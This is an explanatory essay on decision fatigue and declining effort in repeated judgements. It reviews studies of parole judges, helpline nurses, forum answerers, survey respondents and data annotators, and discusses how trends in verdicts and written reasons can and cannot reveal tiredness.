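The fatigue explanation holds only if the cases at the end of a session were no weaker than those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was arbitrary because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers couldn't follow the hearings from their waiting room. The judge chose when to take a break but knew nothing about the next case. The prisoners' previous sentences, time served and rehabilitation plans hardly differed between the start and end of a session.

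Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this. They examined another 227 decisions and interviewed hearing participants, including a parole judge and three lawyers. They learned that the boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually hear prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

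By those figures, if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%. That 20-percentage-point drop is less than a third of the one Danziger and his colleagues reported, so legal representation can't fully explain it. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest case first, which would make the decline steeper.

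In their reply, Danziger and colleagues said that too few prisoners shared a lawyer for this to matter, and that the decline persisted when they controlled for representation. The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds the reply inconclusive. The reply had data on which prisons the prisoners came from for only 5 of the 50 days, and it did not report whether the decline shrank after controlling for representation. A decline can remain statistically significant even when lawyers account for a good part of it. Chatziathanasiou examined the dispute because people who want automated decision aids in courts often cite the study as proof of human bias.

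One result in the original article fits both sides. The researchers had wondered whether judges stop granting requests once they have filled a daily quota, but they found that a judge who had granted many requests so far that day was more likely to grant the next one. Judges may have been more lenient on some days, but similar verdicts would also follow each other if similar cases arrived together, for example from the same prison.

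### A simulated judge who never tires

A false trend can appear even when cases are heard in random order, because the judge decides when to stop. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulates a judge whose verdict on a case never depends on when she hears it.

He generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, both with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The judge worked for up to 60 minutes. If the next case would have taken her past that limit, she had her break first and started the next session with that case.

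The table shows what happens as the limit approaches. The rows for 15 and 5 minutes use percentages that Glöckner describes, and the others follow from his assumptions.

| Time left | Favourable cases that still fit | Unfavourable cases that still fit | Favourable share of cases she hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | nearly all | nearly all | 36% |
| 10 min | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 min | 43% | 81% | 23% |
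| 5 min | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 min | 1% | 13% | 6% |

With five minutes left, for example, the share of favourable rulings is 0.36 × 0.12 ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%. Most of the cases the judge can still fit in are ones she would have rejected at any time of day, so the share falls even though she is no harsher than before.

The cases the simulated judge puts off raise the share of favourable rulings after the break. Because favourable cases take longer, they make up 44% of her working time, so the time limit falls in the middle of one about 44% of the time. Although she never tires, her share of favourable rulings starts at about 45% and falls to nearly zero.

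However, this judge knows exactly how long the next case will take, whereas the real judges, according to Danziger and his colleagues, learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner thinks a rough guess based on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer would be enough. He also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops after whichever case takes her past the limit. This rule alone produces no decline in favourable rulings. But the original graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session, because few sessions lasted that long, and the final case of a session is more likely than others to be a long, favourable one. When Glöckner made the same omission and let verdicts weakly resemble the ones before them, the share of favourable rulings fell by about 15 percentage points.

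He concludes that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, compared with about 65 in the original study. Time management can't easily explain why judges were so lenient first thing in the morning, since they are unlikely to have carried many cases over from the day before.

The original drop may be less extreme than the graph suggests. Danziger and colleagues say in their supplement that it shrinks to about 45 percentage points if one plots only the first 80% of cases in each session. So the near-zero rates come from the last few positions, which only the longest sessions reached.

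Some critics reject the fatigue explanation solely because the effect is so large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, while an attempt by 23 laboratories to reproduce the effect of mental depletion found a difference of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that if hunger affected people this strongly, they would have organised society around it long ago. Laboratory tasks may tire people less than a morning of hearings does, so the comparison isn't decisive, but an effect this large probably has more than one cause.

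*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), a discussion paper, examined rulings from 2005 to 2008 in the same parole system and found a similar but weaker decline. The researchers report that the presence of lawyers doesn't explain it, based partly on separate analyses of prisoners with and without a lawyer. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges aiming for a certain session length were the main cause. Two of the four researchers belonged to the original team, so an independent analysis would still be valuable.

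### Nurses who answer a medical helpline

Nurses on telephone helplines also make dozens of similar decisions in a row, but they have little control over which case comes next. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan and colleagues (2019) studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish helpline. They counted a decision as conservative if the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day. Such a decision is the safest for the caller, but it uses more of the health service's resources.

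The odds of a conservative decision rose by 5.5% with each call since a nurse's last break (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%). The odds rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. If nurses referred half of their callers after a break, they would refer about 60% before the next one. But the time and the number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference. If fatigue caused the pattern, a short break must have removed most of the fatigue, even late in the day.

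Differences among callers could also explain the rise. Nurses may have to delay their breaks when the lines are busy, and people who call at busy times may be more seriously ill. To rule out explanations like this, researchers need to compare tired and rested nurses who take calls from the same pool of callers at the same time.

### The Swedish test

Sweden's helpline provides such a comparison. For *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first explored 203,100 judgements from earlier years to find the fairest tests. They then wrote down their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analyses, and a journal accepted this plan before they had access to the new data. The article reports a new sample of 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses, though its results section lists 160,357 incoming patient calls,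 and the main tests use far fewer.

The first test compares nurses on overlapping shifts. In the early afternoon, nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and handled 4. Both groups received calls from the same queue in close to random order. The second test compares calls just before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with calls just after it, during periods when nurses had little time between calls.

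The first outcome was how urgently the nurse thought the caller needed to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The second was whether she chose her personal default, the rating she gave most often for that type of complaint, such as chest pain. The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher ratings and to choose their default more often.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Difference when tired (95% interval) |
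|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Urgency | 9,648 | +0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| | Personal default | 6,158 | odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break against after | Urgency | 3,794 | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| | Personal default | 2,779 | odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

Andersson and colleagues report that in all four tests the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ratio depends on which effects the researchers considered plausible beforehand. Their stated assumption was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. When such large effects are considered plausible, the test can barely distinguish a small real effect from none. If one instead expects effects of roughly the size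 the study was designed to detect (0.2 standard deviations), the published figures for urgency at the end of a shift give a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

The intervals are a better guide. They suggest that nurses' ratings may have been slightly higher at the end of a shift, but probably by no more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale. That is about half the effect the researchers set out to find, and much too small to explain anything like the parole results.

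Time per call was no clearer a sign of fatigue. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but slightly shorter among nurses at the end of a shift than among those at the start. Fatigue could explain either result, since tired nurses might need more time or ask fewer questions.

Andersson and colleagues also show how a less careful comparison, by time of day alone, could have suggested growing fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at night, when most clinics are closed, so the trend would probably appear even if every nurse were fresh.

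### Placing the two results

The Scottish and Swedish results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found much change over a whole shift. They differ on what happens between breaks, but the Swedish test of this is weaker than it looks because it seems to compare the last five calls before each break with the first five after it. If a nurse takes seven calls between breaks, the first group would contain calls 3 to 7 and the second calls 1 to 5, a difference of only two calls on average. At the Scottish rate, two calls would raise the odds of a conservative decision by 11%, compared with 49% from one break to the next. Even so, the Swedish estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

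The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. The two helplines may differ too. Swedish nurses use a computer system that guides them through the symptoms, which could help a tired nurse ask the right questions.

The wider literature is divided too. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (2025), Maier, Powell and two colleagues, one of them Allan, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests showed significant decision fatigue. The reviewers accept the phenomenon as important but say that researchers have defined it inconsistently and measured it inadequately.

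If fatigue never affected decisions and every team ran a single planned test, about 5% of the tests should be significant. But a team can measure fatigue by time of day, time since a break or number of cases, and can count either more prescriptions or fewer operations as the easy option. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nobody has shown that the published results arose this way, and the Scottish result (p = 0.001) would be unlikely to arise by chance even in ten attempts. But 45% is a poor measure of how often fatigue changes decisions, and a test planned in advance deserves more weight than a typical study in the review.

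### What a trend in verdicts can show

Suppose an organiser shuffles the lawyer's forty memos and schedules the lawyer's breaks in advance, one after every ten memos. Over many days, the lawyer rejects 20% of the memos that come first after a break and 40% of those that come last before the next. Unless the difference is due to chance, position affected her verdicts, and at least a fifth of the memos would have received a different verdict in the other position. She may have been tired or bored, or she may have raised her standards after reading a few good memos. To tell these explanations apart, the organiser would have to change something else, such as the lawyer's pay or the timing of her breaks.

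If she can leave a long memo until after her break, Glöckner's problem returns even though the memos were assigned in random order. The organiser can avoid this by analysing each memo by the position he assigned it, regardless of when she read it.

When the order isn't random, he can adjust only for known differences between the memos, as the parole researchers did. It would be better to have a fresh reviewer and a tired one draw from the same pile at the same time, as in Sweden, or to have two people read the same list in opposite orders, as in the mammogram trial.

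None of these designs shows which verdicts were better. The lawyer may have been too lenient early on and about right later. Accuracy can also fall while the average rating stays the same. If ten callers in every hundred need immediate help, a fresh nurse might identify all ten, while a tired one might pick five of them and five others. Both would give the highest rating to 10% of callers. The Swedish results make a large shift in the ratings unlikely, but they can't rule out mistakes that cancel each other in the average.

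For parole, reoffending data provide at least a partial answer. Meier and colleagues treated a prisoner's position in the session as a kind of lottery for early release. They estimate that each percentage point added to the chance of parole reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, the judges' extra rejections late in a session led to more reoffending, and by this standard their early verdicts were better. But the same result could appear without any effect of parole if prisoners with weaker cases tended to come last, since they would be more likely both to be refused parole and to reoffend. Meier and colleagues found no sign of this in 11 other characteristics they checked, and consider it unlikely.

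## Forum writers whose answers get shorter

The parole judges wrote less when they rejected a request, so a drift towards rejection would shorten their reasons even if they took equal care over every case. Writers on a question-and-answer website have no such default verdict. The person who asked the question can say which answer helped most, so researchers can check whether shorter answers are worse.

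Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017) studied Stack Exchange in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*. Stack Exchange is a group of forums that began in 2008 with questions about programming. Anyone can answer a question, and the asker can accept one answer as the most helpful. The researchers analysed millions of answers from August 2008 to September 2014. They left out questions with a single answer, which the asker might have accepted for lack of an alternative. They counted a session as over once a writer had posted no answer for more than 100 minutes.

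| Measure | Approximate change from the first to the last answer in a session |
|---|---|
| Words | −20% |
| Lines of code | −10% |
| Links to outside pages | −10% |
| Chance that the asker accepts the answer | −10% |

These are relative changes. In sessions of four answers, askers accepted about 36% of the first answers and just under 33.5% of the last. That is about 25 fewer acceptances per 1,000 answers, a small loss compared with the drop in length. But acceptance is a coarse measure of quality, because askers may still accept a hasty answer if the others are no better.

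Fatigue from answering questions is a weak explanation for the decline in quality. Only 3% of sessions contained more than five answers, and quality fell even in sessions of two. Few people are exhausted after writing one answer of about 70 words, though some may have arrived already tired from work.

### Ruling out a mixture of writers

People who write many answers in a row differ from those who write one and leave. On Stack Exchange, askers were more likely to accept answers from longer sessions, probably because more of those answers came from experienced writers. As with the mammogram readers, pooling sessions of different lengths could have distorted the trend, so the researchers compared first and last answers only across sessions with the same number of answers.

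They also ran a test that kept each writer's answers in their original order but shuffled the time gaps between them. Suppose a writer posts six answers, with gaps of 10, 15, 600, 12 and 20 minutes. The long gap divides them into two sessions of three. If the shuffled gaps are 15, 600, 10, 20 and 12 minutes, the first session has two answers and the second has four. The fourth answer, which was originally the first in its session, is now the second.

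Shuffling preserves the differences between writers and any slow change in a writer over the years. If either had caused the decline, the decline should have remained after shuffling. It disappeared, so it depends on when writers actually took their breaks.

This doesn't show that writers were putting in less effort. They chose which questions to answer, and someone may visit the site to answer a question she knows especially well, then move on to others she knows less about. The definition of a session could also contribute. An answer that takes two hours to research and write counts as the first of a new session even if the writer never took a break, and such answers are probably long. Shuffling the gaps would remove both patterns too. Ferrara and colleagues report that other cut-offs gave essentially the same results, which makes the second explanation less likely. They suspect mental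 fatigue, loss of attention or boredom, but say that further work is needed to establish the cause.

Over the long term, answers got longer and were accepted more often. Writers active for more than three and a half years began their sessions with answers of about 72 words, compared with 60 for those in their first six months. In sessions with a single answer, askers accepted 39% of the veterans' answers and 22% of the newcomers'. Some of this improvement may come from weaker writers leaving the site. The decline within a session was similar in both groups.

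When a veteran's answers shrink by a fifth, from 72 words to about 58, they are still about as long as a newcomer's first answers. An organiser who flags everyone below a fixed word count would treat the two reviewers alike. The organiser should instead compare each reviewer's reasons with that reviewer's earlier ones.

### Moving the same question to the end

Writers on Stack Exchange chose which questions to answer, but survey researchers can decide where a question appears. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the position of the questions. The longer the announced length, the fewer people started and completed the survey. When questions came later, people answered them faster, wrote shorter answers to open questions, and rated statements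 in a grid more uniformly. According to Revilla and Hoehne (2020), they also skipped more of the questions near the end.

Because the questions' position varied, harder or duller questions at the end can't explain the difference. Practice could make people faster and more concise, but it wouldn't obviously make them skip questions or give different statements the same rating, so together the changes look more like satisficing or disengagement. People who quit early gave no late answers, so those who remained may have been unusually patient, and the effect on everyone else could have been larger.

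In a long British survey from 1987, however, Catherine Marsh found that people gave about as many responses to open-ended questions asked late as to those asked early, though the number varied more between people for the late questions. Some people may have warmed to the subject while others lost interest, which would leave the average unchanged.

### Saying the same thing in fewer words

Shorter reasons can also be harmless. On her third memo of the day, the lawyer might write, "The argument about notice rests on a 1998 decision that a higher court overturned in 2015, so the client can't rely on it." On the ninth, she might write, "Overturned authority again, as in memo 3." The second reason is shorter, but the organiser can still tell from it what the flaw is and where to find the explanation. She may also be writing less because she has learned which details he needs.

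This explanation fits the forum less well. Each question on Stack Exchange usually comes from a different person, who hasn't read the writer's previous answer, so the writer can't save words by referring back to it. Askers also accepted late answers less often than early ones, which suggests that the shortening did some harm. Some of it may still have been harmless, since length fell by more than acceptance did.

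For reviewers who write to the same organiser all day, the harmless explanation is more plausible. The organiser can test it by asking reviewers to expand a few of their late reasons soon after writing them. Someone who abbreviated a complete argument should be able to do this without rereading the memo.

### Whether giving reasons improves the verdict

Asking for reasons may also change how carefully people judge. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues tested this in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). They had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers gave only a verdict, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page, called a rationale. For each version, five workers judged each of 700 pages.

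The researchers reduced the verdicts to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with existing expert judgements. Individual workers were right 65% of the time without rationales and 80% with them. The majority verdict of five workers was right 84% of the time without rationales and 92% with them. The researchers calculated these figures without using the text the workers had copied, so the improvement came from asking for a rationale rather than from checking it.

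The request may have made people read more carefully, but it may also have driven careless people away. Both versions paid 5 cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked slower. In the data the researchers could check, experienced workers gave about three-quarters of the verdicts in each version, so experience doesn't explain the gain. But experienced workers can differ in how conscientious they are. An organiser whose reviewers can't choose between tasks might see a smaller improvement.

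The extra time largely disappeared with practice. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually took 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without. The researchers followed these people from their first task, so the times didn't fall just because slower workers left. Experienced workers were slightly more accurate than the others, so their speed didn't come from carelessness. But copying a passage takes less work than composing an argument. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, trusted annotators took twice as long when they marked several phrases in each text as when they gave only a verdict.

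### Details that belong to one item

Kutlu and colleagues prescribed the length of each rationale, so its content was more informative than its word count. Software can check whether a quoted passage appears on the page, and a reader can check whether it supports the verdict. One worker quoted a passage about dogs in need of a new home, but rated the page "Definitely Not Relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog. The worker had found the right passage and probably clicked the wrong button.

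In another version of the task, a second worker saw the first one's verdict and quotation and could change the verdict. These second workers corrected 82% of the errors and introduced no new ones. They could also see the page, so the quotation may not explain all the corrections, but their comments often referred to the quotation.

Agreement between people's reasons is a less reliable sign. When the researchers discarded verdicts whose quotations didn't resemble those of other workers, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 92% to 96%, but the same filter lowered accuracy in a 2018 follow-up. The filter can discard verdicts from careful people who relied on different passages and keep those from careless people who all copied the first sentence.

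Specific details are also harder to give when the verdict is negative. A worker can quote one passage to show that a page is relevant but can't show that it's irrelevant the same way, and some workers wrote "N/A". The lawyer has the same problem when she finds no flaw. She might write "No errors found" after an hour of checking or after none, so the organiser should ask which citations she looked up and what she found.

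He could test whether reasons are specific by removing the memos' names from them and asking someone else to match each reason to one of five memos. A reason such as "clear and well argued" fits all five, so the reader would match it correctly about 20% of the time. If a reviewer's early reasons score 90% on this test and her late ones 30%, she has stopped writing about the particular memo, even if her reasons are as long as before. He would first need to spell out any references to earlier memos, or the test would count harmless abbreviations as generic.

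*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way of having readers judge written reasons. For Community Alignment, a dataset for training AI, 3,603 people in five countries chose which of four AI responses they preferred. While being trained for the task, each person explained every choice, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. A group of 500 people could start the main task only if at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high.

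In the main phase, the project asked people to explain 28% of the choices. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Asking for reasons only sometimes saves work, but people who know in advance which choices they must explain may be more careful with those.

Personal preferences have no correct answers, but 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the request. The project removed people who failed two or more. Comparing the failures with the quality of people's reasons would show whether careless choices and poor reasons go together. However, careful people can also give poor reasons. Everyone had to write their reasons in English so that the same team could audit them, although two-thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. A French participant with limited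 English might write short, vague reasons for choices she had considered carefully.

### Reasons drafted by AI

Length is much weaker evidence when reviewers can ask a language model to write their reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They classed participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI, copied a question and pasted in outside text, or pasted text at least once per open question. The table compares participants in the four versions of the survey that allowed pasting.

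| | Suspected of using AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of one open answer | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes in that answer | 4 | 1 |
| Median time on the survey | 607 s | 372 s |
| Correct on a reading comprehension question | 67% | 91% |

By the usual signs, the suspected AI users looked like the more diligent group. Their answers were longer and broader, and the time they took did not differ significantly from the other group's. But fewer of them had understood the explanation they had just read. Xu and Malkin found that the AI systems they tried answered the comprehension question correctly, so they think some people used AI for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

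Going by the published rates, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while most of the other participants came from Prolific, so some of the differences between the groups may reflect the platforms rather than AI use. The study also had no independent record of who had used AI.

In an invented example, 60% of disengaged reviewers and 20% of settled ones write reasons of fewer than 15 words, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a fifth of all reviewers are disengaged, a short reason raises the probability that a reviewer is disengaged from 20% to 43%. If half of the disengaged reviewers who used to write short reasons now paste in long ones from a chatbot, the ratio falls to 1.5 and a short reason raises the probability only to 27%. A long reason also becomes weaker evidence that a reviewer is settled.

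Details specific to the item are less helpful here too. A chatbot that has the whole memo can name its citations and describe its argument, so its reasons would probably pass the matching test. Similar wording across reviewers may still reveal chatbot use. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers resembled each other more closely than the other answers did. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers from paid workers, 14 had relied on such similarity and 28 on unusually fast completion. Checking for fast completion would have missed many of the suspected AI users in the drone survey.

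How often paid workers use AI depends heavily on where organisers recruit them. In the basic version of the drone survey, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. A newer and much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers describe AI-assisted submissions as rare, concentrated among few workers and routinely approved. The histories don't show use of other chatbots, and people who had relied heavily on ChatGPT for paid work may have been less willing to share theirs.

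If a few people account for most AI use, an organiser with forty reviewers might have no heavy users, or one who drafts every reason with a chatbot. Her verdict may still be her own, and the finished text won't show whether the chatbot only tidied up her notes. A record of pasting won't show this either, since some people write in another program first. The organiser could ask for the verdict and a rough note before she can paste anything, then compare them with the polished version.

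Preventing people from pasting doesn't restore their effort. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% still seemed to use AI. And 29% gave answers that can be detected by their length, writing only "yes" or "no" to open questions or something unrelated, such as "traffic jam".

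## Annotators who label data for AI systems

Many of the people who answer surveys on Mechanical Turk and Prolific also work as annotators, labeling data for AI systems. They say what a picture shows, whether a tweet is negative or which of two chatbot answers is better. Some repeat the same small task for months.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nine million labels that workers on Mechanical Turk produced over three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers fitted the image. The researchers expected quality to fall sharply. They treated the majority verdict of several workers as correct, which was reasonable here because their own judgements matched it on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items. The table covers workers who completed at least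 100 tasks.

| Task | Workers counted | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The researchers recorded times only for the checking task, where workers went from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra speed probably came from practice.

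However, measuring accuracy didn't catch workers who ended up writing sentences that were correct for almost any picture, such as (to invent an example) "The sky is blue." Hata and colleagues looked for this shortcut by counting how often workers reused the same pairs of words. They classed about 7% of the people who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions as satisficing, but these shares are rough because the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary.

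The study also can't show whether workers tire within a day. The researchers measured each worker's progress as a percentage of all the tasks they ever did, so someone whose work got worse every evening and recovered every morning would appear steady.

### Quitting instead of trying harder

Hata and colleagues tested whether workers were only as accurate as they had to be. They hired 1,134 people to check descriptions of images. Each task had 58 items, three of which had known answers. The researchers rated workers on their last 30 known-answer items and rejected work from anyone whose rating fell below a threshold, unless they got all three right in the current task. The threshold was 96% for some workers and 70% for others, and only half of each group could see the threshold and their own rating.

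| Threshold | Could see it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 93.6% |
| 70% | No | 93.3% |
| 96% | Yes | 95.2% |
| 96% | No | 94.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still got about 94% right, which is good evidence that they weren't aiming for the minimum. Almost all of them also kept working if their rating fell below 70%, and many brought it back up.

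The results for the high threshold are harder to interpret because so many people left. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once their rating dropped below it. They might have been unable to do better or unwilling to try, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The accuracy comparison also covers only people who completed more than five tasks, about 670 of the 1,134.

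Workers who quit hadn't necessarily reduced their effort either. Two errors in 30 items were enough to put a worker below 96%. A worker with 94% accuracy, about the average, has a 54% chance of making at least two errors in any 30 items. A worker who tried equally hard throughout would therefore probably have fallen below the threshold eventually.

The accuracy figures for the nine million labels also leave out people who gave up early, such as a worker who got bored after 20 tasks and left. Workers with fewer than 100 tasks produced between 6% and 34% of the labels, depending on the task. For the workers who were included, the researchers compared each person's late tasks with their early ones, so the departure of weak workers can't have hidden a decline among those who stayed. Each record ends when the worker quits, so a slump just before quitting should show up in the final tasks, where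 the average drop was at most 1.3 points.

If people on Mechanical Turk stay accurate partly because they stop when they have had enough, the result doesn't carry over to the lawyer with forty memos on her desk, who can't leave. The difference may not matter much to someone who buys labels, because people who leave produce no more bad labels.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project that went less well. Over about ten weeks, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in their native language, Setswana, which is spoken in South Africa and Botswana. The labels were positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. After 65 training tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500.

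The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that corrects for chance. For *k* labels, it is

κ = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

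The students also got faster, with the median gap between one label and the next falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds in the sixth batch. But hurry is a poor explanation for their disagreement. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and their pace had already levelled off when agreement dropped most. An organiser who saw only the start and end of the project might miss this and conclude that the students had rushed and become careless. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

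Abdulmumin and colleagues see a better sign of what they call autopilot in runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the students had more runs of five or longer. However, run length also depends on how common each label is. If tweets come in random order and the annotator judges each one separately, then

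average run length ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a perfectly careful annotator would have an average run of about 1.6 identical labels. If the shares changed to 10%, 30% and 60%, the average would be 1.85. Longer runs could therefore mean that students had stopped reading, that the later tweets were more often neutral, or that students had started to require stronger language before calling a tweet negative. To check whether an annotator has stopped reading, an organiser should compare her average run with the one expected from her own label shares in that batch.

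A shift in what the three students counted as negative fits the disagreements fairly well. By far the most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, with 1,448 cases, compared with 420 between positive and neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgement was negative, but annotators can easily draw that line differently from week to week when people are being ironic. If the students' decision thresholds drifted apart, agreement would fall even if they all kept working hard.

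Agreement hardly depended on a tweet's length or on how clearly software recognised it as Setswana, so the researchers argue that the students became less engaged. But these are weak measures of how hard it is to recognise irony. The university calendar gives their explanation some support. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of a term, and the seventh took a month and overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester.

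### Labels given within the same minute

Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period and, where possible, label the same tweets together online.

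There is a less encouraging explanation, which is that the labels weren't independent. According to the article, the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels. But people who start at the same time and work separately soon drift apart. Suppose each tweet takes 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. After 100 tweets, two equally fast people will typically be three or four minutes apart. If the students had merely started together, many tweets should fall in the second row of the table. Only 120 do, compared with 901 in the first. (If the software showed the tweets to each student in a different order, labels within the same minute should have been rare coincidences.)

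The numbers look more like the result of three people labeling the same tweet at the same time, perhaps in the same room, and possibly discussing it. That would also explain why kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the labels are more than a minute apart, then stays at 0.80 for up to a day. Energy and habits of interpretation are unlikely to change that much within minutes and then stop changing. This is an inference from the timing that the article does not confirm.

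If this is right, much of the decline in agreement may have come from the students no longer labelling together. The average time span was less than a day for the first two batches and over 20 days for the last. Kappa was about 0.68 across all tweets whose labels were more than a minute apart. If the students had labelled four-fifths of the first batch together and none of the last, kappa would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.68 without any change in effort, which is three-quarters of the actual decline.

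Working together would make the early labels look better than they were. Suppose three people each get 80% of items right when choosing between two labels. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one person decides and the others follow, agreement is perfect but the majority is right only 80% of the time. An organiser who followed the researchers' advice to label together could therefore raise agreement but lose the accuracy gained by having three annotators.

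The records show that the students agreed with each other less and less, but not whether the late labels were worse, because none of the tweets had a known answer. High agreement would not have proved the labels were good either, since three disengaged students who marked everything neutral would have had a kappa of 1. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that future projects start each batch with a few tweets from the training set, which would show whether an annotator now labels the same tweet differently.

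### The same texts a few weeks later

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 25 people labelled the same items twice. They read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Ten of them were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week, another 174 or 175 over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

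The second time, the annotators' average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. But they also rated their workload higher (61 out of 100, up from 51), reported more effort and frustration, and were less satisfied with their performance. An organiser who looked only at time and workload could suspect that they were tired and taking less care.

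The repeated texts make this less likely. Annotators gave almost the same number of technique labels as before (1,816 compared with 1,821), and the experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence (3.3 per text, up from 2.3). People who were making less effort would probably write less. Non-experts barely changed on either measure.

On average, annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for a given technique. Use of the vague label "liking" fell by 25%, use of the more specific "labeling" rose by 46%, and the most common switch was from "liking" to "labeling". Random slips should have produced about as many changes in one direction as in the other. Markiewicz and colleagues take this shift as a sign that people had learned to tell similar techniques apart.

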